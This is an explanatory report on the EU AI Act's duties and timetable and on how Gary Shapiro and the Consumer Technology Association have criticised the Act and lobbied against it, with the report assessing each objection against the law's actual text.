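# Gary Shapiro, the Consumer Technology Association and the EU AI Act

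## Who are Gary Shapiro and the CTA, and what does the EU AI Act require?

Gary Shapiro is an American trade association executive and author who has led the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) since 1991. The CTA lobbies the US government on behalf of technology companies and owns CES, the trade show it puts on in Las Vegas each January. Shapiro also criticizes European technology law, including the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

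### Shapiro and his association

Shapiro has spent nearly his whole career in the organisation. According to the Consumer Technology Association (2026), he first dealt with it in 1978, as a law student at a firm that represented part of the Electronic Industries Association. He joined the staff in 1981 and took charge of what is now the CTA ten years later. He has testified before Congress more than 20 times and written over 1,500 commentaries.

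On 1 January 2026, Shapiro became executive chair while staying on as chief executive. On 1 May, Kinsey Fabrizio, who had joined the CTA in 2008 and was already its president, succeeded him as chief executive. Shapiro still leads the board and remains a spokesperson for the CTA and CES. Fabrizio had already worked on AI policy, asking Congress for a federal AI framework in 2025.

In an October 2025 filing with the US Trade Representative, the Consumer Technology Association (2025) said it had over 1,200 member companies, including manufacturers, developers, distributors and retailers. It described 80 percent of them as start-ups or small and medium-sized companies. In a note for a congressional hearing five years earlier, the Consumer Technology Association (2020) claimed more than 2,200 member companies, with the same 80 percent share of small ones. The association may have lost members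 or changed how it counts them. The 2025 figures imply roughly 240 larger members, a group that the CTA said in 2020 included some of the world's best-known brands.

The CTA has two stakes in Europe. Its members sell there, and American companies that put AI products on the EU market must follow the AI Act. The CTA also runs the trade show CES, which over 142,000 people attended in 2025, including more than 57,000 from outside the United States. Exhibitors pay for their space, and the CTA puts the show's profits back into its services for the industry, according to the World Economic Forum's *Consumer Technology Association (CTA)*. If a European start-up never gets a product to market, the CTA loses a potential exhibitor. So the CTA has reasons to complain about European rules whether or not its complaints are sound.

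### The rules of the AI Act

Duties under the Act depend on role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers who sell into the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use the output of their systems. The law exempts military systems, systems solely for scientific research, and people who use AI privately. It also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

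Within that scope, the duties depend on the risk:

- Article 5 bans some practices outright. Examples are social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils (except for medical or safety reasons).
- Providers may sell high-risk systems, but only if they meet a long list of duties.
- Article 50 sets transparency duties for certain systems. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic sound, images, video and text. Deployers must disclose deep fakes.
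- For everything else the Act demands very little. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", and that is about it.

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is through Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws covering products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. The second is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. A provider can treat an Annex III system as exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but must document that judgment and register the system. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

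The provider of a high-risk AI system has to run a risk management process, use training and test data of adequate quality, write technical documentation, keep logs, give deployers usable instructions, and design the system so a human can oversee it. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The provider needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the AI system meets these requirements. After the sale, the provider has to monitor the AI system and report serious incidents.

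General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules because they can do a wide range of tasks and so do not fit a scheme that sorts systems by intended use. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Only the Commission supervises these rules. Building a product on someone else's model does not by itself make a company responsible for the model provider's duties.

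INNOQ's *Article 99* lists the maximum fines: €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3 percent for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving the authorities false information. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the lower applies to small and medium-sized ones. For breaching a high-risk duty, a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined at most €150,000, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise depends on staff numbers and finances, so a small American company can qualify too.

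Small firms may also use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and authorities must judge their quality management in proportion to their size. They can apply to a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which a company develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision before launch. Every member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. The simplified route mostly makes it cheaper to prove compliance. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that it leaves many of the substantive requirements in place.

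### The timetable and the digital omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. Its duties were to start in stages, with most of the high-risk rules due on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later.

That schedule depended on technical standards, which turn a phrase like "adequate accuracy" into something an engineer can test. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. But the standards were late. In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels industry association, expected only a few of them by the middle of the year and several not before late 2026 or 2027 (*AI omnibus*, 2026). Member states should also have named their enforcement authorities by August 2025, but only a limited number had done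 so. DIGITALEUROPE lobbies for lighter rules, but lawmakers came to agree with it about both delays.

The Commission responded on 19 November 2025 with a bill, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which it presented as a simplification of how the Act works in practice. Parliament and Council adopted an amended version on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. In the recitals of the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers blamed delays in the standards and national authorities for "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", and added that they did not mean to reduce the level of protection. They thus conceded that the original dates were unworkable, but not that the duties were wrong.

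| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, including the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems that were on the market before August |
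| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

As of early December 2026, the bans, the literacy duty, the rules for general-purpose models and the transparency duties apply. No company has to meet the high-risk duties yet, and these make up most of the law.

The omnibus did more than move dates, and the Commission did not get everything it asked for. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) compares the Commission's bill with the final law. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start some months after it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. The Commission also wanted to drop the AI literacy duty for companies. The two institutions kept a softer version, under which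 companies must support their employees' AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. The new bans were not in the bill. The Commission's plan to extend much of the relief for small firms to "small mid-caps", the next size up, survived almost unchanged. These companies now also get the lower ceiling on fines, except for banned practices.

A narrower definition of "safety component" may be the most useful change for makers of consumer electronics, because the definition determines whether the AI in an ordinary product counts as high-risk.

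### A wristband and a heart monitor

A CTA member might, for example, sell two products in Europe. One is a fitness wristband that gives AI-written exercise tips. The other is a heart monitor that uses AI to look for irregular rhythms and needs third-party certification as a medical device.

The wristband connects to a phone by radio, so it comes under EU radio equipment law, which is on the Annex I list. But its AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a listed product or be such a product itself, and that product must require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body.

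The exercise tips fail the first condition. Since the omnibus, AI that only assists users or adds convenience, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the similar example of a connected toy that recommends music. The wristband should also fail the second condition, because an outside check no longer counts if the law requires it only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

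A bad tip might push a runner with a weak heart into dangerous exertion, and the law treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health, whatever the maker intended. But in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission asks for more than a theoretical possibility of failure, and it expects many consumer systems, such as smart home appliances, to stay outside the high-risk group. A careful maker would still want to write down why its tips are harmless. Even if the maker were wrong, the second condition would normally keep the wristband out of the high-risk group.

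So the wristband's maker has light duties under the Act. It must support its staff's AI literacy, tell users they are dealing with an AI if the tips come as a conversation, and mark generated text or speech. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers the wearer's health data separately. The maker's duties could change if the wristband also inferred the wearer's mood from biometric data, because it could then count as an emotion recognition system, an Annex III category. An employer who used it to read staff's moods would violate a ban that already applies.

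Under EU device law, products in class IIa and above need approval from a notified body, an independent certifier. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) treats AI devices in those classes as high-risk under the AI Act, but not basic class I devices. The heart monitor therefore meets both conditions, and from 2 August 2028 its maker will have to meet all the high-risk requirements as well as those in device law.

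The certifier checks the AI requirements as part of the device procedure, so the maker does not need a separate approval for them. It can also build the AI duties into its existing quality management system. Under the transitional rule, if the maker lawfully sells even one unit before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design. If the product's software changes every few months, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on how regulators interpret "significant".

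Whether medical devices should be under both the AI Act and medical device law is still in dispute. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to move them to the part of Annex I where AI requirements reach products only through the sector's own legislation. Parliament wanted the same, but the Council preferred to keep both sets of rules. The Council's position prevailed in the omnibus, as the industry association MedTech Europe reported with some disappointment, and only machinery was moved. The Commission's proposal remains part of a separate revision of device law, which was still under negotiation in June 2026, according to a progress report by the secretariat of the Council of the European Union, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). The omnibus also obliges the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent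 protection, so that it can limit the matching duties in the AI Act. The heart monitor's maker may therefore have fewer duties in 2028 than the law lists today.

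## What has Shapiro said about the Act and European technology rules?

In December 2018, more than two years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, Shapiro wrote in *The U.S. Cannot Afford to Stifle Innovation in its Technology Industry* that the EU was planning "innovation-choking rules" for AI.

### Before the Act became law

The 2018 article mostly concerned Congress, which was about to hold hearings on whether American technology companies had abused their market power. Shapiro wanted lawmakers to leave the companies alone and used Europe as an example of what not to do. He called the GDPR, which had begun to apply half a year earlier, "overbroad, vague". He accused EU leaders of using antitrust law as a cover for attacks on American firms, and he warned against American rules "emulating Europe". He did, however, ask for a uniform federal privacy law. A note under the article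 describes the views as his own, although the CTA has the article on its website.

He cited a World Economic Forum study as evidence. He said it found that the region had produced no billion-dollar start-up in 2017, while the United States had produced 32. But the privacy law only started to apply in May 2018, so it can hardly explain a shortage in 2017.

Shapiro did not always criticize Europe. In April 2023, while the European Parliament was still working on the AI bill, he wrote about competition with China in *America can't ignore its own strengths as it competes with China* (2023) and did not complain about EU rules. If anything, he took Europe's side, because he thought the Biden administration had angered its allies with the "made in America" conditions in the Inflation Reduction Act. He wanted more trade with friendly countries.

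Shapiro returned to the complaint in December 2023. In *By learning from others the US can remain exceptional* (2023), a RealClearMarkets op-ed, he praised the United States for not following the EU in "rushing into a permission-based approach to innovation". The op-ed appeared on 8 December, the day Parliament and Council negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act. "Rushing" is an exaggeration, because the bill was by then more than two and a half years old. "Permission-based" is also too broad. Most AI systems need nobody's approval under the Act, and for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The phrase fits products that need an outside certifier, such as medical devices, but those needed one before the Act too.

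A few days later, in an interview for GamesBeat's *CES 2024 will highlight consumer AI*, he argued that Europe had fewer billion-dollar start-ups per head largely because it put privacy "way above innovation". He said China did the reverse and had bigger data sets for AI as a result. He called cookie banners a "time tax" on everyone who uses a European website and blamed European privacy law for putting many smaller companies out of business. But he credited Europe with having a single law that any company could learn and follow, which the United States lacked.

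In the same interview he described the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for very large platforms, as "a minor hassle" for big companies, but he expected it to shut out smaller ones that wanted to build AI products. It is hard to see how the DMA would do that directly, because its duties bind only the few companies that the Commission designates. His description fits the GDPR or the AI Act better. Four months later he described the DMA very differently.

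### The op-ed of April 2024

Shapiro's fullest attack on European rules is an April 2024 op-ed in RealClearWorld, *Rather than Innovating on its Own, Europe is Kneecapping American Tech*. He was answering Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, who had told CNBC that Europe had a vibrant innovation ecosystem. Shapiro agreed that the continent was full of ideas and noted that the CTA's own scorecard ranked the EU as an "Innovation Champion", but he asked why so few of those ideas had grown into large companies.

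To show the gap, he said that 36 of the world's 50 largest technology companies were in the United States, ten in East Asia and three in Europe. Those figures add up to 49, and he did not say where the list came from. He added that Europe had not produced a $100 billion technology company in 30 years, and that all its technology companies together were worth 30 percent as much as one of America's top four.

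The last of these figures looks too low. Even without other European firms, the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML and the German software company SAP were together worth nearly $600 billion at the time, about a fifth as much as Microsoft, the most valuable of the four American companies. The claim about $100 billion companies was defensible when he made it, because ASML and SAP are both more than 30 years old, but Spotify, which two Swedes founded in 2006, passed that value within a year. Still, Shapiro was right about the general picture, and American companies continue to dominate any such ranking.

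Shapiro's argument is weakest when he explains the gap. He attributed it to European legislators, who he said "regulate first and ask questions later", a line he credited to Klon Kitchen, a managing director at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies. But in April 2024 the AI Act was not yet law and the GDPR was six years old, so neither can explain 30 years without European giants. Shapiro could answer that the AI Act is the latest product of an old habit, but then his figures would be evidence about the habit, not the Act. In later interviews he also named Europe's many languages and slow supply of capital as causes, and repealing the AI Act would change neither.

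Shapiro devoted one sentence of the op-ed to AI regulation, fewer than 40 words out of more than 700. He called the EU's approach "a sweeping set of new rules" that makes compliance harder for start-ups and other small innovators, but he did not mention any duty, cost or affected company. He moved on in the next sentence, which begins "But it's not limited to AI".

Most of the rest is about competition law. Shapiro called the DMA a "prime example" of European leaders extracting value from American rivals instead of building their own. The Commission had designated six companies as "gatekeepers", five American and one Chinese, and could fine them up to 10 percent of global revenue. Shapiro warned that the proceedings against Alphabet, Apple and Meta could cost tens of billions of dollars that might otherwise pay for research and jobs. The first fines, in April 2025, were far smaller, at €500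 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. He also said that no gatekeeper was European, but in May 2024 the Commission added Booking, an Amsterdam company with an American parent.

He then turned to Amazon's plan to buy iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Amazon dropped the deal in January 2024 after the Commission objected on competition grounds, and iRobot laid off nearly a third of its staff. Shapiro argued that Amazon's money would have helped iRobot compete with state-backed Chinese rivals. His case grew stronger when iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and its Chinese contract manufacturer took it over, though the company might have failed under Amazon too. The Commission was using its merger powers, which are separate from both the AI Act and the DMA.

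Shapiro also put some of the blame on Washington, accusing the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of sending staff to Europe to help stop the iRobot deal. He urged American leaders to call the EU's measures "discriminatory and predatory barriers to trade". The word "discriminatory" is at least understandable for the DMA, since nearly all the companies it then covered were American. But the AI Act puts the same duties on European and American providers, and nothing in the op-ed supports the charge against that law.

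### Three interviews in the autumn of 2024

Shapiro sounded much friendlier six months later, when the CTA was about to hold CES Unveiled, a smaller preview of its trade show, in Amsterdam. He told The Next Web that Europe "has the advantage, frankly" of EU-wide rules on privacy and AI (*What European founders need to know about US vs EU market expansion*, 2024). A company expanding across the United States has to deal with laws that differ from state to state. Constantijn van Oranje-Nassau, the start-up envoy of the Dutch organisation Techleap, agreed that common rules were good but feared that national authorities would bring back fragmentation by each interpreting the AI Act differently.

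Shapiro spoke to Euronews at the event in mid-October (Davies, 2024, *Why balancing Europe's AI regulations is a difficult juggling act for start-ups*). He welcomed rules such as the GDPR but said that many European government rules "discourage innovation". He said Americans worried that other regulations, particularly on AI, made it "harder for small companies to start a business". He wanted the United States and Europe to work together on regulation because both faced a challenge from China. He said "the battle here is not between Europe and the US" but between freedom and totalitarianism.

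That is much more favourable than "predatory" or his 2018 description of the GDPR as "overbroad, vague". He may have changed his mind about privacy law, or he may have been polite to his hosts. His earlier remarks suggest he may also dislike much of what European privacy law demands but like having a single law. Davies paraphrased his welcome for the GDPR rather than quoting it, so it is difficult to tell how warm it was.

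Founders from two small companies at the Amsterdam show had mixed views on the rules. Parya Lotfi, a co-founder of the deepfake detection company DuckDuckGoose, said that EU privacy law restricts the data available for training AI, and that her company had built systems that need less of it in response. Alexandra Pinto Castellanos, the founder of the AI chip company Hoursec, thought such rules were necessary to keep AI under control. Neither was talking about the cost of complying with the AI Act, which is Shapiro's main concern.

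Shapiro was less polite about three weeks later in GamesBeat's interview *Pivoting in politics, tech, antitrust and economic growth*. He gave it on 4 November, the day before the US presidential election, and said Europe's mistake on AI was that "they made it so difficult and expensive for any startup to get involved". He presented this as the CTA's belief "as an organization", whereas in 2018 he had spoken only for himself. He wondered whether the next US government would adopt the kind of rules that, in his view, had made Europe uncompetitive, and ended by joking that regulation was now Europe's "number one export".

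This is Shapiro's most direct criticism of the AI Act, but he made it three months before companies had to comply with any of the Act's duties. Start-ups could already have been paying lawyers to prepare, and investors could already have been nervous, but he gave no example of either. In the same interview he blamed a fall in American start-up activity on the FTC, whose hostility to acquisitions had left investors with fewer ways to cash out.

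His audience probably explains much of the difference in tone. In Amsterdam, he was promoting an event that depends on European exhibitors. In the op-ed and the November interview, he was addressing Americans about what their own government should do, and he used Europe as a warning. In all three, he said that AI rules burden small companies.

### On stage at CES, and since

Shapiro's biggest platform is the CES keynote, and he has not used it to criticise the AI Act in recent years. In his January 2025 speech, which TWICE's *CTA's Shapiro* covers, he called for policies that help start-ups and for guardrails to protect "safety, privacy, and fairness", then criticised American immigration policy and tariffs. The CTA also gave awards for innovation-friendly policy to Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, all of which are bound by the Act.

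In his 2026 speech, Shapiro first named "trade restrictions and shifting tariffs" as what was not working, according to TWICE's *CES 2026*. He then criticised policies "shaped by fear instead of facts" and mandates on design instead of performance. He may have had Europe in mind, but the description would also fit many American laws. He does not name any European law in TWICE's reports of the two speeches.

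Shapiro has used equally harsh language about American regulation. In an April 2025 interview with the Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, he praised Trump for removing American regulation that was "choking innovation, choking our economy" (Bluey, 2025, *Trump, Tariffs, and Tech*). He had also used the verb "choke" about the EU in 2018. In a December 2025 statement from the CTA (2025), he backed federal preemption of state AI laws, which is consistent with his praise for Europe's single set of rules.

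His two most recent interviews are milder. Before CES 2026 he told the business writer Bernard Marr that successful systems "reward innovation and don't discourage new entrants". Marr (2026) reports in *The Big Ideas Shaping CES 2026* that Shapiro worries large companies can absorb compliance costs while small ones struggle. He wanted government and industry to write regulation together, with start-ups taking part, and did not want to abolish it.

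Shapiro's latest statement comes from Milan, where the CTA held a preview event in October 2026. He told Vels (2026), in *Europe's culture of freedom acts as a magnet for talent*, that Europe's freedom attracts talented people and that its schools train creative engineers. He contrasted this with China, where he said the state gives citizens a social score. He still listed complex regulation among Europe's problems, along with slow access to capital. As a remedy, he suggested that pension systems put more money into innovation, but he did not suggest changing the AI Act.

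In these articles and his quoted remarks from 2018 to 2026, Shapiro never names the Act or discusses any of its provisions. He talks about Europe's "approach" to AI, or its rules in general, so anyone who wants to test his view has to put the argument together first.

### His argument, put together

A good version would leave out the company rankings, which are mostly older than the laws he blames, and the DMA, which is a separate dispute. It would build on the point about small companies:

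1. Complying with a detailed AI law takes legal advice, paperwork and testing, and much of this costs about the same whatever the size of the company.
2. A large company can absorb that cost. A start-up may have to drop the product, launch it somewhere else, or go without investors.
3. Start-ups matter a great deal for innovation. They can change direction faster than big companies, which tend to protect the products that already make them money.
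4. The AI Act imposes these costs across the EU, while the United States has no comparable federal law, and founders and investors can move.
5. So Europe ends up with fewer new AI companies and less innovation than it would have had under lighter rules, and the large companies face less competition.

Shapiro has said most of this himself. He made the second step in Marr's interview and the third in the November 2024 GamesBeat interview. The comparison in the conclusion is an addition. He usually compares Europe with the United States, which differs from it in many ways besides AI law, but the argument depends on comparing Europe with Europe as it would be under lighter rules.

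This version of the argument does not depend on European hostility to American companies. If it is right, the Act could even help the largest of them, because they can afford to comply and their smaller European rivals may not be able to. It is therefore an odd reason to call the Act a barrier to American trade, though small American exporters would have the same problem as European start-ups.

Much depends on the first step, where the Act treats companies very differently. The maker of the fitness wristband could probably meet its few duties in a few days, but the maker of the heart monitor will have far more to do. If that company has ten employees, Shapiro's worry is reasonable.

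## What has the CTA asked governments to do, and do its objections fit the law?

Shapiro has not discussed any provision of the AI Act in his articles, but his staff have done so in a government filing. On 30 October 2025 the CTA asked the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements, to list the Act as a foreign trade barrier. Ed Brzytwa, the CTA's vice president of international trade, and Michael Petricone, its senior vice president of government affairs, signed the filing, but Shapiro did not.

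### The October 2025 filing

Each spring the USTR publishes the National Trade Estimate, a report on foreign trade barriers, after inviting public comments. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) asked the USTR to include every measure in its filing in the 2026 edition and to "take a strong stand against these measures" in trade negotiations. The roughly 40-page filing also covers digital services taxes, Indian import permits and Mexican customs rules. Less than a page of it concerns the AI Act, and the CTA did not ask for the Act's repeal or for any particular amendment.

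It made four objections:

1. The definition of AI is so broad that it captures common software.
2. The Act regulates by level of risk but leaves it unclear how to assess that risk.
3. The duties for high-risk systems are unfeasible, for example because they require "error-free datasets", and the Act does not divide them clearly between providers (who develop a system) and deployers (who use it).
4. The scope of the bans "varies widely" between the Commission's proposal and the positions of Parliament and Council.

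The CTA concluded that these problems would probably stifle innovation and limit American companies' access to the European market. It did not estimate the cost or name any product that a member had withheld from Europe.

The fourth objection is suspect because Parliament and Council had settled their differences almost two years earlier. The filing contradicts itself on whether the EU had adopted the Act. The CTA wrote that the EU had done so in August 2024 (it adopted the Act in June, and the Act entered into force in August), but two paragraphs later called the Act a "proposed regulation" whose adoption "may happen as early as November".

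That sentence would have made sense in the autumn of 2023, when negotiators were close to a deal, and the CTA probably wrote the passage then. It was already out of date when the Consumer Technology Association (2024) used nearly the same text in its October 2024 filing. Yet the CTA did update other parts of the 2025 filing, which mentions a French tax vote held only eight days earlier. The entry on Canada is also out of date, since the CTA asks for changes to an AI bill that had lapsed in January 2025.

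An objection to an old draft can still be right about the final law, so each of the four needs checking.

### The definition of AI

The CTA had a good case against the Commission's 2021 draft, which defined AI as software built with any of a list of techniques. The list included statistical, search and optimization methods, which much ordinary business software uses.

Article 3(1) of the adopted Act uses a different test, under which a system is AI if it operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The wording closely follows a definition that OECD members, including the United States, agreed on in November 2023. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also exclude basic data processing, simple forecasts based on averages, and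 programs that rely on classical heuristics, such as older chess software.

The Act's definition of an AI system is still broad. It covers a spam filter that learns from examples, although the filter's maker has almost no duties under the Act. The definition matters much more for sensitive uses. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Credit scoring is on the Annex III list of sensitive uses, so the model is probably high-risk if it is an AI system. The Commission's guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression from the definition, but they do not clearly settle the bank's case and do not bind the courts, so competent lawyers could disagree about whether the model is covered.

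So the CTA's first objection still holds for borderline cases like this one, but not for common software in general.

### What counts as high-risk

The second objection is the CTA's best. Under the 2021 draft, every system with an Annex III use was high-risk. The final Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, which can include a tool that only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption made the law less burdensome, but it also replaced a fairly clear rule with a judgment that the provider has to make and defend.

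A tool that converts CVs to a standard layout should qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks the applicants will not, because it profiles people. A tool that summarizes each CV for a recruiter and filters out details as unimportant is harder to classify. It could count as preparation, or it could decide in practice who gets an interview. If the provider calls it low-risk and the authorities disagree, they can require the provider to make it comply with the Act, and they can fine the provider if it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

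The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. Companies had no official guidance when the CTA filed its complaint, and the Commission then missed the deadline. Its 2026 draft guidelines and the narrower definition of "safety component" in the digital omnibus have since removed much of the doubt for consumer products such as the fitness wristband. Software makers whose products fall near the edge of an Annex III category have less help, though the duties don't apply until December 2027.

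### Error-free data and the division of duties

The demand for "error-free datasets" comes from the old 2021 draft, in which Article 10(3) required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet. A collection of a million X-rays, for example, will contain some wrong labels however careful the hospital was.

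Parliament and Council changed the sentence, and the adopted Article 10(3) requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. A provider can therefore comply with imperfect data, so the CTA's only example of a technically unfeasible duty is not in the law. The provider still has to examine the data for biases and gaps and document what it did, which costs money.

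The complaint about providers and deployers is harder to dismiss, although the basic division between their duties is clear enough. Article 16 lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems. Article 26 has a shorter list for deployers, who must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs they control. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

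Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a retailer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

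A retailer may not realize that it has crossed this line, and what counts as "substantial" modification is open to dispute when a company keeps adjusting a model. The Consumer Technology Association described the same difficulty in its March 2025 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, which said that retailers "may fall somewhere in between" developers and deployers. It asked for clear definitions in American policy but did not propose a way to draw the line. The EU does have a rule for these cases, even if some of them will end up in court.

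### The bans

The fourth objection was out of date before the CTA filed it. Parliament and the Council did disagree about the bans in 2023, most of all about facial recognition. Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public spaces altogether, while the Council wanted exceptions for the police. The final Article 5 bans its use by law enforcement except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and the police normally need prior authorization from a court or an independent authority.

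By October 2025 the bans had applied for almost nine months, and the Commission had published guidelines on them. The CTA complained about a disagreement between draft texts, but that disagreement no longer existed. It could have argued instead that some terms remain vague. For example, Article 5 prohibits "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that cause significant harm, and a company that designs persuasive apps might reasonably be unsure which techniques that covers.

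The CTA also overlooked stronger objections. The duties for general-purpose models had started in August 2025 and affected the largest American developers immediately, but the CTA described those rules as "discussions and proposals". It did not mention the late technical standards or the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law. A heart monitor maker has more reason to worry about either of these than about the definition of AI.

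### Letters, trade lists and Brussels

In March 2023, over a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, the CTA joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) and seven other groups in signing a letter that listed provisions of the Act among "additional discriminatory measures". The 2025 entry on the Act does not repeat that charge, which is an improvement, since the Act imposes the same duties on European and American providers.

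However, a law does not have to discriminate to get on the USTR's list. The Trade Act of 1974 requires the USTR to identify "significant barriers to, or distortions of" American exports, investment and electronic commerce. A costly product rule could meet that description even if it costs everyone the same. That standard is easy to meet, and many American product rules would meet it too if European exporters kept a similar list.

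In its 2024 report, the Biden administration's USTR cut many digital rules from its list of trade barriers, arguing that the list had come to include measures that might be valid exercises of a country's authority to regulate. The consumer groups in the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, TACD (2024), welcomed the change and noted that the AI Act, then still a proposal, was among the laws dropped. The CTA and 14 other organizations protested to Congress in the National Foreign Trade Council's *USTR's Flawed Approach to Digital Trade* (2024). They argued that the statute requires the USTR to list barriers whether or not it thinks them justified, and that the USTR can then decide which ones to act against.

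Their side got what it wanted under President Trump. NetChoice (2025), another industry group, praised the 2025 report for addressing the AI Act, so the Act was already on the list when the CTA asked for its inclusion in October 2025. The CTA also thanked the administration for taking up several of its earlier concerns. The USTR (2026) released the next edition on 31 March 2026, and it again lists the Act as a trade barrier, according to St. Louis (2026) in *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*. St. Louis directs the trade program of the consumer group Public Citizen and opposes the listing.

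The CTA got the listing it wanted, but it was far from the only group asking for it. CCIA, which represents computer and communications companies, sent the USTR a list of 516 digital trade barriers in 61 countries and described such filings as one of the main bases for the report (CCIA 2025). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) also named the AI Act and, unlike the CTA, gave a figure for the costs to large American companies. The CTA's half-page probably made little difference, because the administration was sympathetic and the Act was already on the list.

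Getting the EU to negotiate over the Act may be harder. The Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had already said it was "not part of trade negotiations from our side". Three weeks after the CTA's filing, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, but it had its own reasons, and European industry had also been asking for a delay.

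In its comments on the AI Action Plan, the CTA made a narrower request than in its trade filings. It wanted the administration to oppose foreign rules that require testing AI models before release, and to start by warning European governments against "overreaching regulations implementing components of the EU AI Act". This request fits the law better, because the Act does require providers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The EU was also still drafting its code of practice for those providers in March 2025, so American pressure might have influenced the details. The CTA also wanted the administration to use its leverage from tariff talks to remove barriers, while avoiding tariffs that raise consumer prices. Many CTA members import the goods they sell, so the group has good reason to prefer threatening tariffs to imposing them.

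Other industry groups sent the Trump administration a letter with a similar message on 12 March 2025. They urged it to "assertively engage foreign governments" against AI policies that weaken American leadership, and they worried that other countries would copy the EU's rules. Stieffatre, in *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*, names CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce among the signatories but does not mention the CTA, so the letter should not be attributed to the CTA without the full list of signatures.

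The CTA made all the requests described here to the US government. It is unclear whether it also lobbied the EU institutions. The EU Transparency Register, where organizations declare their lobbying of those institutions, and the published responses to the Commission's consultations on AI could show whether it did.

### One federal law at home

The CTA's criticism of Europe also supports its campaign for Congress to pass a single AI law that would preempt, or override, state laws.

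The CTA's earlier demand was somewhat different. In *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro*, prepared for a Senate forum on AI, privacy and liability in November 2023, Shapiro (2023) described China and the EU as "undesirable extremes". He argued that China regulated AI in the interests of the state and at the expense of privacy, while European rules on personal control of data would curb investment and burden small companies. He did not name the AI Act. He also asked for federal preemption, but in a privacy law. On AI, he promoted the CTA's policy framework, published a month earlier, which sorts systems by risk and gives developers and deployers different responsibilities.

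Those are also the two main ideas of the AI Act. The CTA differs from the EU mostly in how much it would make compulsory. The CTA would let companies choose measures that suit their own systems, and would give legal protection (a "safe harbor") to companies that certify themselves against an accepted standard.

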